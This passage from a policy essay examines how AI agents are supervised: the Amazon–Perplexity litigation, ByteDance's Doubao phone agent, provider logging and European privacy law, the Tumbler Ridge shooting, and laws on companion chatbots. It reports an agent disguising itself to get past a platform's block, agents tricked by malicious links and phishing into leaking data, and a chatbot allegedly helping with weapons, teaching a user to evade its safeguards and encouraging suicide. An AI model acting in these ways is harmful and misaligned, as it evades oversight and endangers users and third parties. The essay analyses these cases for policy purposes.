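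All of this concerns code, where a command that deletes a database looks dangerous to anyone who knows what it does. A mistaken purchase of four tickets to Lisbon is harder to recognize, because a household reviewer would have to know what the family meant, have access to the school's email, and have some reason to doubt that email. Chrome withholds that access from its critic to protect it from malicious text.

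False alarms would also be a problem. In the invented household, a reviewer that wrongly stopped 1% of harmless actions would raise about 36 false alarms a year while stopping about three harmful actions. If it referred every stopped action to the parent, eleven in twelve referrals would be mistakes, and she would soon treat them the way Chrome's users treated certificate warnings. The reviewer's false alarm rate therefore matters about as much as its catch rate, but Anthropic's published comparison with manual review gives only the catch rate.

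An automatic reviewer also moves oversight from the user to the provider. If it misses a kind of problem, it does so for every household that relies on it at the same time, whereas tired people make different mistakes. But the provider can also correct it for everyone at once. The company also has a harder time blaming the parent. When its agent shows her a purchase screen, it can point out that she approved the dates, but when its own reviewer lets the purchase through without asking her, the only check that failed is the company's.

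## Platforms that block agents: Amazon against Perplexity and the Doubao phone

A website or app can refuse an agent's action even if the user has approved it and the provider's reviewer has let it through. The airline that sold the family tickets for the wrong week could have blocked their agent at the search page. Amazon has tried to keep agents out with software and in court. Its case against Perplexity led to the first ruling by a US federal appeals court on whether agents may use online platforms for their users, according to The Indian Express's *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity's AI shopping tools*.

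### What Comet did on Amazon's site

Perplexity, an AI company, released its Comet browser in 2025. Comet runs on the user's own computer and has an optional agent called the Assistant. According to Judge Milan Smith's appeals court opinion in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (2026), the Assistant shops by taking screenshots of the browser and sending them to Perplexity's servers, which reply with instructions for navigating the site. It can also log into the user's Amazon account and place orders.

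The companies had clashed before Comet existed. In *Demand to Cease and Desist*, Amazon's lawyer Moez Kaba (2025) complained that in November 2024 Perplexity had bought goods for its customers through a few Amazon accounts that it managed, which could have made returns difficult. He wrote that Perplexity stopped and promised to keep its agents out of the store until the two companies agreed on terms.

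A browser normally identifies itself to each website with a short label called the user-agent string. Amazon alleges that Comet sent the same label as Chrome, so the Assistant looked like a human customer, according to PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*. Kaba wrote that Amazon asked Perplexity in August 2025 to identify its agent, Perplexity refused, and Amazon blocked Comet. He claimed that within 24 hours Perplexity had released a version that got around the block. The companies dispute whether Perplexity knowingly altered the label.

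An agent that identifies itself is easy to block, so its provider has a reason to hide the agent's identity. But a shop that can't recognise an agent can't warn its provider about a fault or treat the agent's orders with more care.

Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, and a similar California law. Under the federal law, Amazon had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation and obtained information, causing losses of at least $5,000 within a year.

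Perplexity compared the Assistant to Apple's Safari browser filling in a customer's address at checkout. It argued that both are software with no intentions beyond what the user wants, so the user is the one shopping. Amazon replied that Safari passively displays pages, whereas the Assistant moves through the store by itself on directions from Perplexity's servers, so Perplexity should answer for what the Assistant does.

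### The injunction

Judge Maxine Chesney ruled for Amazon on 9 March 2026, though she had earlier indicated it was a close call. She found that Comet entered customers' accounts with their permission but not Amazon's, and that the customers' permission wasn't enough, according to Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026). She relied on an earlier case in which Facebook had told the company Power Ventures to stay off its site. Power Ventures still had messages sent there for its users, and the appeals court held it liable.

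Chesney's order barred Perplexity from using AI agents on Amazon's systems, or using Amazon accounts to do so, and required it to destroy the Amazon data its agents had obtained, according to Mondaq. Perplexity argued that it would lose its head start in AI shopping. Chesney answered that people could still use Comet on other websites, Courthouse News reported.

The order probably never took effect. Chesney suspended it for seven days so Perplexity could appeal, and the appeals court then put the order on hold until it had heard the case.

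### Why the appeals court reversed it

On 4 August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, threw out the injunction. It held that Amazon was unlikely to prove that Perplexity had "accessed" its computers, because the user had accessed them with the Assistant's help.

The court first described how Comet works. When a customer opens an Amazon page in Comet, the browser on her computer requests the page from Amazon. The Assistant then analyses what the browser displays and may send some of it to Perplexity. Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly.

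The court then turned to the statute, which punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a protected computer. It read "whoever" to mean a person, which excludes the Assistant because it is a tool. The law firm Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) makes this point central. But it doesn't settle whether the user or Perplexity accessed the protected computer, because the definition of a person that the court cites includes companies. The main reason to choose the user is that the requests come from her computer.

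The court also applied the rule of lenity, under which judges read an ambiguous criminal law in favour of the accused. The hacking law is mainly a criminal statute, and Amazon's reading could have made customers criminals for helping Perplexity gain unauthorised access. If the parent had asked Comet to reorder school socks from Amazon, she might have been aiding a federal offence. The court thought Congress was unlikely to have intended that.

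The Ninth Circuit also found Amazon's evidence of harm weak. Amazon's claim that the Assistant might choose a worse price or delivery method was too abstract. Only one of the security risks Amazon's expert described involved a shopping website, and that website wasn't Amazon. The court wrote that an injunction would "impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology."

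*Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026), on Eric Goldman's blog, describes Chesney's ruling as "a shockingly poor effort" to apply the hacking law to agents. Her order was short, but the Ninth Circuit accepted that no earlier case fitted well, and that in *Power Ventures* it had simply assumed that the company accessed Facebook's computers.

### What the ruling leaves undecided

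The court ruled on a preliminary record and limited its ruling to those facts. It left open whether Perplexity could control the Assistant in such a way that Perplexity itself accessed Amazon's servers. It also didn't decide whether Perplexity might be liable for the Assistant's actions under other laws, including tort law. If Comet had bought the family's tickets for the wrong week, the ruling wouldn't stop the parent from suing Perplexity, but it wouldn't help her much either, because who accessed a website is a separate question from who is at fault for a mistake made there.

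The ruling may not protect Muse, because Muse browses from a computer in Meta's cloud, so Meta's machines contact Amazon's. Meta could still argue that the user directs the visit, but it would lack the technical fact that helped Perplexity most, which is that Perplexity's machines did not contact Amazon's. The ruling would then give less protection to agents that run on the provider's own computers, an odd result for oversight because those are the agents a provider can most easily watch and stop.

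On 10 September, the Ninth Circuit refused to reconsider Amazon's bid to block Perplexity, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon filed an amended complaint eleven days later, accusing Perplexity of making a claim to the appeals court that was contradicted by evidence from its own servers.

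At a hearing in November, the judge indicated that a claim about the actions of Perplexity's employees might be viable (Eslinger, 2026, *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*). On 1 December she trimmed the suit but let Amazon's claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads go ahead (Eslinger, 2026, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*). If the iPhone and iPad version browses on Perplexity's computers, that would explain why the judge treated it differently.

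### Blocking Muse by contract

In a footnote, the Ninth Circuit noted that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service with its users. Amazon did so on 20 September, when it began blocking Muse after Meta refused to remove Amazon from the agent. Shoppers saw a message saying that "continued access by an unauthorized AI agent violates Amazon's Conditions of Use".

Meta isn't a party to those conditions, as Search Engine Journal's *Amazon Blocked Meta's Muse, And Robots.txt Had Nothing To Say* (2026) points out; they bind the shopper. Amazon objects to Meta's conduct, but it is enforcing a contract with customers who may not know how their agent identifies itself. A customer who got around the block would be the one in breach, and Amazon could presumably close her account.

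Amazon complained that Meta had never told it that Meta's agent, Muse, would visit the store, that Muse doesn't identify itself, and that it appears to capture and store customers' login details. Meta had already said that Muse "has no visibility into people's passwords or payment methods" because it keeps them in secure storage, where the agent can use them without seeing them. Both descriptions could be accurate if Meta holds the passwords but the model never reads them. Amazon would then have to trust Meta's storage.

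Amazon also publishes a robots.txt file, which websites use to ask automated visitors to stay out of some or all of their pages. On 22 September Amazon was using it to ask 99 named agents to stay away entirely, according to Search Engine Journal. Agents can ignore the request, and Amazon had no name to list for Muse. Meta had said at launch that Muse's browsing "will appear as your activity", meaning the user's.

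### The Doubao phone

In China, ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, tried to give an agent control of a whole phone. In December 2025 it released a preview of an assistant based on its chatbot, Doubao, on a Nubia phone made by ZTE. ZTE gave the assistant a system-level permission that Android withholds from ordinary apps, so it could read the screen and simulate taps in other apps. A user could ask for the cheapest price on a rice cooker, and the assistant would open several shopping apps and search each one.

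Within days, users reported that WeChat, Tencent's messaging and payment app, was logging them out or warning them about an abnormal login. Tencent said that it had taken no special action and that the assistant had probably set off existing security measures. That is plausible, since software that taps through a messaging app looks much like a hijacked account. ByteDance switched off the assistant's ability to operate WeChat.

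People also reported trouble with Alibaba's shopping and payment apps and with some banking apps. ByteDance then restricted the assistant further, limiting its use in financial apps, in some games, and for collecting rewards that apps offer to human users. It made these changes within about a week of the launch, without a court order.

ByteDance had permission from the user and the phone's maker, but not from the apps. Chinese law already had a model for requiring an app's consent as well as the user's. In 2016 a Beijing court ruled that Maimai, a networking app that had taken users' data from the social network Weibo through an official interface, needed consent from both Weibo and the users. The case concerned data, so it doesn't settle whether an assistant needs an app's permission to press its buttons.

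A double-consent rule for agents would let a second party check one before it acts. A bank could require an assistant to identify itself and hand the screen back to the customer before any transfer, while a household has no comparable bargaining power. But each app could also refuse agents for any reason or none. A user would need permission from dozens of companies to let an agent operate her own phone, and any of them could withdraw it after launching its own assistant.

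### Removal from stores and browsers

Apple and Google can stop an agent before it reaches any shop. They review apps before listing them and can reject an update or remove an app later. Since November 2025, for example, Apple's rules have required apps to tell users and get their permission before sharing personal data with an outside company's AI.

Disabling installed copies is a stronger power than removal, which mostly keeps out new users. Chrome can disable an extension that Google has identified as malware, and Google's Play Protect can disable a harmful app on an Android phone. A shopping agent that runs as a browser extension would therefore be easier to stop than one that users download as a desktop program from the developer's website.

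In April 2024, Apple's App Store removed three AI image apps that had advertised the ability to make nude pictures of people without their consent. Apple acted after the news site 404 Media sent it links to the apps and their advertisements. The case shows that a store can act quickly on clear evidence, but Apple's review had let the apps in.

App store review is likely to work less well for agents. A store can't foresee how an agent will read each family's mail, and changes on the provider's servers can alter the agent's behaviour without a new version of the app for the store to examine.

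### When the company doing the blocking also competes

Platforms have good security reasons to want to know when an agent is visiting. A shop or messaging service has to distinguish its customers from thieves using stolen passwords, and an undisclosed agent makes that harder. Kaba cited published research in which one malicious link made Comet's assistant leak data, and an audit in which Comet followed a phishing email to a fake site and asked the user for her banking details. A shop might also notice a fault before the provider did. If thousands of agents suddenly ordered the same item twice, Amazon would see the duplicate orders and could pause them before they shipped.

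The Ninth Circuit's doubts about Amazon's evidence don't show that these risks are small, because the judges were deciding whether Amazon needed an urgent injunction, and Perplexity said it had fixed the problems.

But some of the harm Amazon describes is commercial. Kaba objected that Comet doesn't offer customers the option to add a product to an existing delivery, and Amazon later objected that Muse bypasses its personalised shopping pages. These features can help customers, but Amazon also sells advertising and product placements that agents may ignore. In Perplexity's words, agents "don't have eyeballs to see the pervasive advertising" on the site. Perplexity has its own interest in this argument, since it benefits when shoppers start their purchases in Comet instead of at Amazon.

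Amazon also makes shopping agents. It had launched a shopping chatbot, Rufus, and was testing Buy For Me, which buys products from other companies' websites while the customer stays in Amazon's app, according to PPC Land's *Amazon demands Perplexity stop AI shopping in Comet browser dispute*. Its chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors that Amazon was in talks about possible partnerships with outside agents. In China, Alibaba connected its own Qwen assistant to its shopping and payment apps in January 2026, about a month after users reported trouble using Doubao in those apps.

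A platform's security concern can be real even if the platform also has a commercial motive. One way to test the concern is to ask whether the platform would admit a rival agent that met the same conditions as its own. Amazon's demand that agents identify themselves does well on this test, because it is easy to meet and helps with fraud. Its robots.txt file does worse, because many of the agents it turns away already identify themselves, including one of Google's shopping agents. Some of the others only collect text for training AI, though, and a shop may have separate reasons to refuse those.

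Amazon compares itself to a restaurant that can decide whether to work with a delivery app. Ocado and Sainsbury's made that kind of choice when they agreed to work with Muse in the UK. If a restaurant refuses, diners can order from another one, but an assistant that can't use WeChat is of limited use to most people in China. The comparison therefore gets weaker as a platform gets bigger, which is also when competition law becomes relevant.

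### What competition law requires

US antitrust law rarely forces a company to do business with a rival, so Perplexity or Meta would struggle to use it to get into Amazon's store. EU law goes further. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on Google's refusal to make Android Auto, its system for car screens, work with an app for finding and booking charging points. The court held that a dominant company can break the law by refusing to connect its platform to an outside app if it built the platform for others to use. The company may refuse if the connection would threaten the platform's security or integrity. If the only problem is that the necessary software doesn't exist yet, the company must normally develop it within a reasonable time.

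The Digital Markets Act places duties on a few very large platforms, called gatekeepers, without requiring regulators to prove an abuse first. Article 6(7) requires a gatekeeper to give other companies free access to the same operating-system features that its own services use. In January 2026 the European Commission opened proceedings to specify what this means for AI services on Android, where Google's Gemini is the privileged assistant. The proceedings were due to take six months and could lead to binding measures on Google.

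Gemini can already operate some Android apps for its user, subject to Google's permission controls. Equal access would let the parent choose another company's agent for the same work. Google could still impose security measures, but it would have to justify them as strictly necessary and proportionate. For instance, it could reasonably require every agent to ask before making a purchase if Gemini has to ask too. A rule that only Gemini may press buttons in other apps would be much harder to defend.

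Giving more agents deep access to phones would also lead to more mistakes there, and some of their providers will have weaker safeguards than Google's. That is a reason for Google to test the agents against published conditions, but not a good reason to let it choose its own competitors. A faulty Gemini would have the same access, and nobody outside Google would have tested it.

The Act does much less about shops and apps that refuse agents. Amazon's marketplace is a gatekeeper service, but Article 6(7) covers only operating systems and virtual assistants. Article 6(9) lets a customer have her data passed continuously to a company she chooses, so an agent could receive her order history, but it doesn't give the agent a right to place an order. An assistant on an Android phone in Dublin might therefore get every system feature that Gemini has and still be refused by apps, as Doubao was by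 WeChat.

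## What providers must read to supervise agents, and the cost to privacy

Amazon only has to recognise an agent to block it, but a provider that supervises an agent has to know what the user asked for, what the agent saw and what it did. Much of that information is about people who have never used an agent.

### What an agent's log contains

A full log of the family's booking would contain the prompt, the screen contents, the tool calls and the outcome. The prompt is the parent's request for flights in the school holiday. The screen contents are everything the agent read, including the school's email and the airline's pages. The tool calls are the commands it sent to other software, such as a search of the parent's mailbox or an instruction to pay. The outcome is the booking and anything that followed, such as a cancellation or a complaint.

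Meta would need at least the date of the school's email to catch the wrong week. It would also need the text of the email to investigate hidden instructions that made an agent forward bank letters.

A mailbox search for "school holiday" might also return a message from another mother about her son's operation and one from a former husband about custody. Both could end up in the log, although the agent used neither. People who write to an agent's user probably don't know that the agent exists or might read their messages, according to the Irish Data Protection Commission's *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools* (2026). Malcolm gives the example of an agent that goes through someone's contacts to send out invitations. The provider may then hold the guests' details before they know about the party.

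Providers read logs to find faults in their products and to find dangerous users. Someone looking for a fault in how Muse reads dates doesn't need to know whose mailbox the dates came from. But a provider can't close an account or call the police without identifying the user, so searching for dangerous users intrudes more on privacy.

### How long providers keep it

Providers change their retention terms often. Under the terms in force at the end of 2025, OpenAI removed a ChatGPT conversation within 30 days of the user deleting it, unless it had a legal or security reason to keep it. For Operator, its early browsing agent, it had allowed itself 90 days to have more time to study how people might abuse agents. Anthropic also deleted most chats within 30 days of a user's request, but kept chats for up to two years if it had flagged them as breaking its rules, and for up to five years if the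 user allowed training on them. Google kept Gemini conversations for 18 months by default, and for up to three years if its human reviewers had seen them.

Supervision is therefore one reason companies keep data longer, but deleting everything quickly can also hurt users. If the parent booked in March and discovered the mistake at the airport in July, a provider that deleted its logs after 30 days could no longer tell her why the agent chose that week.

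### The order to keep deleted chats

Once a company has a log, other people can ask for it. The New York Times and other publishers are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, and they argued that chats users had deleted might show ChatGPT reproducing their articles. In May 2025 a federal magistrate judge in New York ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs it would otherwise have deleted. The order covered ordinary free and paid ChatGPT accounts, but not OpenAI's products for large companies and universities.

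Users who had deleted chats about an illness or a divorce, expecting them to be gone within a month, weren't parties to the case. OpenAI objected on privacy grounds and lost. Its duty to keep new chats ended that September, but it still had the ones it had already saved. The court later ordered it to give the publishers a sample of 20 million chats with identifying details removed.

The publishers wanted evidence about OpenAI's product, not about any particular user. Still, the order shows that a company can't guarantee it will follow its own deletion policy. An agent's log would be more useful to litigants than a chat log. In the parent's divorce, for instance, her former husband's lawyer might ask for the record of everything her agent had read and bought. Meta could refuse the request, but it might have to comply with a court order.

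### Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, including five students and an educational assistant at the secondary school, and then shot herself. OpenAI had closed her ChatGPT account in June 2025 without telling the police, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026).

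OpenAI's monitoring had flagged conversations describing violent scenarios, according to ARY News' *OpenAI banned Canada shooting suspect months before attack* (2026). About a dozen employees debated what to do, and some urged the company's leaders to warn the authorities, the Wall Street Journal reported, as cited in UNN's *New details emerge in the Tumbler Ridge mass murder case*. The leaders decided against it. OpenAI's rule was to contact the police only about "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others", according to CityNews' *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT account banned in 2025 for references to violence* (2026). The company said referring too many people to the police raises privacy concerns and can cause distress, for example when officers turn up unannounced at someone's home.

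#### Whether monitoring prevents harm

OpenAI's monitoring software and staff picked one woman out of a very large number of users about eight months before she killed eight people. After the attack, OpenAI could also give the Canadian police information about her use of ChatGPT.

Finding her did not prevent the attack, however. She had a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after the police published her name, according to Castanet's *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account*. Joveski (2026), in *Report alleges ChatGPT gave Tumbler Ridge advice on making 3D-printed weapons*, describes a later media report alleging that in the months before the attack ChatGPT advised her on assembling and using 3D-printed weapon accessories and took part in graphic violent fantasies. The American journalist who revealed some of her conversations learned that the chatbot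 had also taught the shooter how to get around its safeguards, according to Vennavally-Rao (2026), in *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI*.

If some of those conversations took place on the second account, closing the first one meant OpenAI no longer knew which user to watch. A ban works best against someone who needs that particular account, and she could open another.

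Nobody can know whether a call to the police in June 2025 would have stopped the attack. The police might have found nothing they could act on, or they might have connected the call with other signs. CityNews reports that Roblox had banned the attacker's account over a game about a shooting spree, and that she had posted about psychotic breaks and an interest in mass shooters. OpenAI was in no position to put these signs together, and the police would have had a better chance.

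#### Whether it goes too far

The argument against referring more people rests on how rare attackers are. Suppose that 100 million people use a chatbot and ten of them are planning an attack. The software flags nine of the ten and wrongly flags one in 10,000 of everyone else. Staff would then have about 10,009 people's conversations to read, nearly all of them belonging to novelists, angry teenagers and people with dark jokes. (All these numbers are invented, and real ones could be much better or worse.)

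Suppose that under a strict rule, staff refer 1% of the harmless people and six of the nine dangerous ones. The police would visit about 106 homes and find a would-be attacker in six of them. Under a looser rule, staff might refer 10% of the harmless people and eight of the nine dangerous ones. The police would make about 1,008 visits, roughly 450 more for each additional attacker found.

Many people would accept 450 distressing visits to prevent one massacre, but some visits to dangerous people would prevent nothing, and some visits to harmless people could go badly wrong, especially if the person is ill or afraid of the police. Staff would read the same 10,009 people's conversations under either rule, so OpenAI's stated worry about police visits leaves out a large part of the loss of privacy, which had already happened by the time the employees held their debate.

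I think the case supports referring more of the people whose conversations staff have already read and found alarming. The company had already intruded on her privacy, and several of its employees believed the danger was real. The case gives much weaker support for flagging more conversations, since the software had flagged her account.

After the attack, OpenAI promised the Canadian government that it would get better at catching banned users who return, strengthen its protocols for contacting the police and set up a direct point of contact for Canadian police. But its letter, as Castanet quotes it, still describes the threshold as "an imminent and credible risk", so it is hard to tell whether OpenAI lowered the threshold or only promised to apply it better.

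An agent's provider would have more evidence than a chatbot's provider for judging whether a user is dangerous, because it sees purchases and messages as well as conversation. A user who describes a shooting may be writing a story, but is much more worrying if their agent is also ordering weapon parts. The same records would reveal far more than chat logs about all the users who order nothing dangerous.

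British Columbia's privacy commissioner also asked OpenAI in February for information about the attacker's interactions with ChatGPT. The office opened an investigation in June when OpenAI did not comply, and in September ordered the company to produce the material. OpenAI has asked a court to review the order. Among other things, the commissioner wants to know whether the chatbot used personal information appropriately, including whether its responses might have influenced behaviour. So a privacy regulator also needs the chat logs to check a company's supervision.

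### What European data protection law allows

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which the UK has kept in similar form, does not apply to people who handle personal data for purely personal or household purposes. The parent therefore needs no legal ground to let an agent read the school's email. But the company is not exempt, because the regulation expressly applies to those who provide the means for such processing.

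Contract terms can't change that by calling the provider a mere helper. Whether a company is a controller, meaning that it decides why and how to use the data, depends on what it actually does, according to an ICO report on advertising summarised in Hunton's *UK ICO Publishes Report on Data Protection Expectations for AI-Enabled Online Advertising*. A company that reads logs to improve its agent or catch criminals has chosen those purposes itself.

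#### A legal ground for reading other people's mail

Every use of personal data needs a legal ground. The parent can consent to Meta's use of her own data, but not the school secretary's. Meta can't rely on its contract with the parent for the secretary's data either, because that ground covers only the data of people who are party to the contract. Meta would probably have to rely on legitimate interests, which requires a genuine interest, processing that is necessary for it, and a judgement that the secretary's interests don't outweigh it.

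Checking whether an agent misreads dates would probably pass that test if Meta kept only the dates. Keeping the text of every email for two years in case it proved useful probably wouldn't, and would also be hard to justify under data minimisation, the rule that a company may use only the data it needs for its purpose.

The email about the boy's operation is a harder case, because using health data also requires an exception from a short list, and none obviously fits routine product monitoring. Supervision can also create sensitive data. The ICO considers that guessing a health condition from a chat and using the guess to target advertising involves sensitive data, even if the guess is uncertain. By the same reasoning, software that labels a user as suicidal creates health data about her.

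EU governments want to loosen this rule. In October 2026 the Council of the EU proposed exceptions, with safeguards, for some uses of sensitive data in developing and operating AI systems, according to Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap Data Protection Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026). Negotiations can't begin until the European Parliament adopts its own position.

#### Keeping enough to replay a mistake

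Data minimisation conflicts with good engineering. Maran and colleagues advise providers of high-risk agents, whose behaviour may drift, to record enough to replay a chain of actions. Replaying the chain requires keeping the material the agent read.

As a compromise, Meta could log a reference to the school's email and its date, and fetch the text again, with the parent's permission, only if something goes wrong. This fails if she has since deleted the email, but it keeps most of her mailbox out of Meta's records.

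The EU's ePrivacy Directive adds a rule on the confidentiality of communications, which Maran and colleagues say applies whenever an agent reads emails or messages. The EU has been cautious about exceptions to that rule, even for very serious crimes. A temporary exemption let companies voluntarily scan private messages for child sexual abuse material, but Buza and Giardini (2026) reported in *Global Digital Policy Roundup* in April that it had expired after the European Parliament voted against extending it. That exemption was written for messaging services, so it doesn't settle what an agent provider may do. Still, a provider that scanned every connected mailbox for signs of crime couldn't safely assume that a good purpose made the scanning lawful.

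Ireland's Data Protection Commission has ruled out using the logs to train models on private messages that agents can reach. Several companies dropped plans to do so after the commission told them that it would breach the GDPR. The commission also regulates Meta, whose EU headquarters are in Dublin. If Meta found that Muse misread school emails, it would have to correct the fault without training on families' real emails, perhaps by training on thousands of invented ones. The commission's statement covers only training, so it leaves open how much of an email a provider may read to check that its agent is working.

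### Whether the ban on general monitoring covers agents

Article 8 of the EU's Digital Services Act bars authorities from imposing a general duty on intermediary services to monitor the information they transmit or store, or to look for illegal activity. Intermediary services include internet providers and companies that host other people's content.

An agent provider fits this category only in part. The notes the parent saves in Muse's memory look like hosted content, but the choice of flights doesn't, because Meta's system, not a user, produced it. A law requiring Meta to check its agent's bookings for errors would therefore probably be compatible with Article 8, while a law requiring it to search all connected mailboxes for crime would come close to what the article forbids. Maran and colleagues take a similar approach in applying the Digital Services Act to agents that operate as, or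 within, intermediary services, so a provider may fit the category for one function of a product but not for another.

Article 8 also restricts only what the authorities can demand. A provider may still choose to monitor everyone, and intermediaries don't lose their liability exemption under the Act merely because they search for illegal content voluntarily and in good faith. The GDPR and the confidentiality rules limit voluntary monitoring. The result is a little odd, because a democratic legislature can't require a hosting service to carry out the most intrusive kind of supervision, but the service may try to justify it under its own policy.

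### What privacy regulators expect

In 2025, the Global Privacy Assembly, an international forum of privacy regulators, adopted a resolution on meaningful human oversight of decisions involving AI (Future of Privacy Forum, 2025). The following June, the data protection authorities of the G7 countries discussed agents, including the lack of human oversight, but issued no joint statement on them (Mondaq, *G7 Data Protection And Privacy Authorities Discuss Key Data Protection Issues*).

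In November 2026 the Assembly adopted a resolution on privacy-protective agentic AI in Brussels. It urges organisations to consider privacy risks when designing or using agents, and encourages developers to research and adopt innovative solutions, according to the Hong Kong outlet HK01's *私隱公署打擊「起底」奪全球執法大獎 牽頭草擬代理式AI私隱決議* (2026). Such resolutions don't bind companies, and this one is too general to settle how long a provider may keep a screenshot. The Assembly also adopted a resolution on privacy-enhancing technologies at the same meeting, according to *AI and Education* from the French regulator CNIL. Those technologies may matter more for supervision.

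The ICO co-sponsored the resolution on agents. According to Malcolm, the ICO expects companies to build in privacy from the start, reduce risks of harm to users and the wider public, and be able to show at any time how they comply. A provider can hardly show that it reduces harm without evidence of what its agents do, but privacy by default gives it a reason to collect less. The ICO could usefully say how much evidence is enough in the guidance it plans for spring 2027.

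The ICO's advertising report gives a partial answer. The ICO doesn't regard reviewing results afterwards as sufficient human oversight. It expects an organisation to understand an AI system's objectives, what kinds of personal data it can access, what actions it may take and when a person can step in. A provider can know all of this from its agent's design, without opening anyone's log.

Spain's regulator published guidance in February 2026 that Maran and colleagues summarise by its "rule of 2". Without human oversight, an agent should not do all three of these: process untrusted input, access sensitive data and take autonomous action that affects people. The parent's agent can do all three, since anyone can email her, her mailbox contains medical letters, and the agent can send messages. She could satisfy the rule by approving each message herself, though tired users often approve requests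 without checking them. Meta could instead remove one of the three abilities, for example by having the agent draft replies that only she can send. That would reduce the need for supervision without anyone reading more of her mail.

### Supervising agents with less reading

The table compares four less intrusive designs by what they could still catch.

| Design | What the provider sees | Wrong holiday week | A user planning violence |
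|---|---|---|---|
| Checks on the user's device | Nothing, unless the device reports a count | Caught in that home if the check compares dates | The agent can refuse to help; nobody else finds out |
| Aggregate analysis | Counts and broad patterns | Visible as a pattern across many homes | Not identified |
| Review only on a trigger | Full records of flagged tasks | Found if the user complains or software flags it | Can be identified, as at OpenAI in 2025 |
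| Private cloud computing | Whatever the sealed system is built to release | As with checks on the device | Not identified, unless the system releases flagged cases |

Aggregate analysis suits the family's problem well. Suppose Muse makes a million bookings a month, and people cancel 2% of them within a week. Meta logs the age of the message behind each booking but none of its text. If 10,000 bookings relied on messages more than six months old, Meta would expect about 200 cancellations. If it saw 1,200, it would know something was wrong without reading any emails. Even 500 such bookings would be enough to reveal the problem, since the same cancellation rate would produce about 60 cancellations instead of the expected ten.

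This works only if Meta has recorded the right detail. If it had logged the airline and the price but not the age of the message, it could not have picked out the extra cancellations from the other 990,000 bookings. Anthropic's Clio system looks for unexpected patterns by having a model summarise conversations and group the summaries. Staff see only groups large enough to hide individuals. But a model still reads every conversation, and a rare fault that hits three households would never form a group large enough for staff to see.

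Reviewing records only after a complaint or an automatic flag can fill that gap. The parent could complain and agree to share the record of that one booking, and an engineer would see the school's email but not the one about the operation. Automatic flags need more care. In the invented chatbot example above, staff reviewed only flagged accounts but still read the conversations of 10,000 harmless people.

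Checks on the device are the most private, but an agent such as Muse works on a remote computer. Private cloud computing is meant to give such an agent similar protection. Apple's Private Cloud Compute handles requests too large for a phone on servers that Apple says its own staff can't look into. It deletes the data after each request and lets outside researchers inspect the software. An agent that works while the user sleeps would be harder to protect this way because it has to store its memory and keep access to the user's accounts between tasks.

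The sealed system could still compare dates, block known attacks and release approved counts, so Meta could find most faults in its product. Meta could not identify a dangerous user unless it built in a way to release flagged conversations. Courts and police could then ask for any conversations released that way, and a government might press the company to flag more. Without such a release, an order like the one against OpenAI would produce very little, but Meta would also have no record to explain the wrong booking. The parent would need her own copy of the log, stored where only she could open it.

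## Companion chatbot laws that put safeguards on the operator

Companies that search their users' conversations for signs of danger mostly do so by choice. New York and California, however, require companies that offer companion chatbots, AI systems people talk to as a friend or partner, to watch for users who may be thinking of suicide. These laws place their duties on the operator, broadly the company that makes the chatbot available to users, and do not depend on a deployer.

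Under the EU AI Act, the parent is not a deployer because their use is personal. But New York's law (New York Senate, 2025) defines a "user" as anyone in the state who uses an AI companion "for personal use", so the operator has duties because the use is personal.

### The deaths behind the laws

In 2024 Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son killed himself after developing a relationship with a chatbot on Character.AI, a service where people talk to invented characters. His family said the chatbot had encouraged him. Garcia's lawsuit was one of the first prominent cases of its kind, and Character.AI settled it, according to *States Step in Where Congress Stalls on AI Safeguards for Kids* (Tulfo and Liu, 2026). In 2025 the company closed its open-ended chats to users under 18.

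Adam Raine, a California teenager, died by suicide in 2025 after conversations with ChatGPT. His parents allege that it gave him information about methods, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs bills that aim to make social media, AI chatbots safer* (2026). A California Senate press release promoting a bill in response says the chatbot mentioned suicide 1,275 times, six times as often as he did. The count comes from the bill's supporters, but if it is roughly right, very simple software could have detected the danger.

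In December 2025, 42 attorneys general wrote to the main AI companies about at least six deaths allegedly involving chatbots, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Attorneys general press AI companies over chatbot safety lapses*. Tulfo and Liu report that by June 2026, lawmakers in 49 states and the District of Columbia had introduced 464 bills on chatbot safeguards and AI in health care.

### New York's law of 2025

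New York's law took effect in November 2025. A product counts as an AI companion only if it simulates a lasting human-like relationship, remembers earlier conversations to personalise later ones, asks unprompted emotional questions, and keeps up a dialogue about personal matters. The law excludes customer-service bots, internal business tools and systems "primarily designed and marketed" for efficiency, research or technical help.

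An operator may not provide a companion chatbot without a protocol for detecting expressions of suicidal thoughts or self-harm and referring the user to a crisis service such as the 988 hotline. It must also tell users that they aren't talking to a human, at the start of a conversation (once a day is enough) and at least every three hours during a long one.

The law requires "reasonable efforts" but doesn't define an "expression" of self-harm or say which efforts beyond the referral are reasonable, according to Mondaq's *California and New York Launch AI Companion Safety Laws*. A user who writes "I won't be around for Christmas" may be suicidal or may be going on holiday, and the operator has to decide whether its software should respond. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $15,000 a day that go to a suicide prevention fund. Users can't sue under it, according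 to Manatt's *New York's Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect*.

### California's two laws

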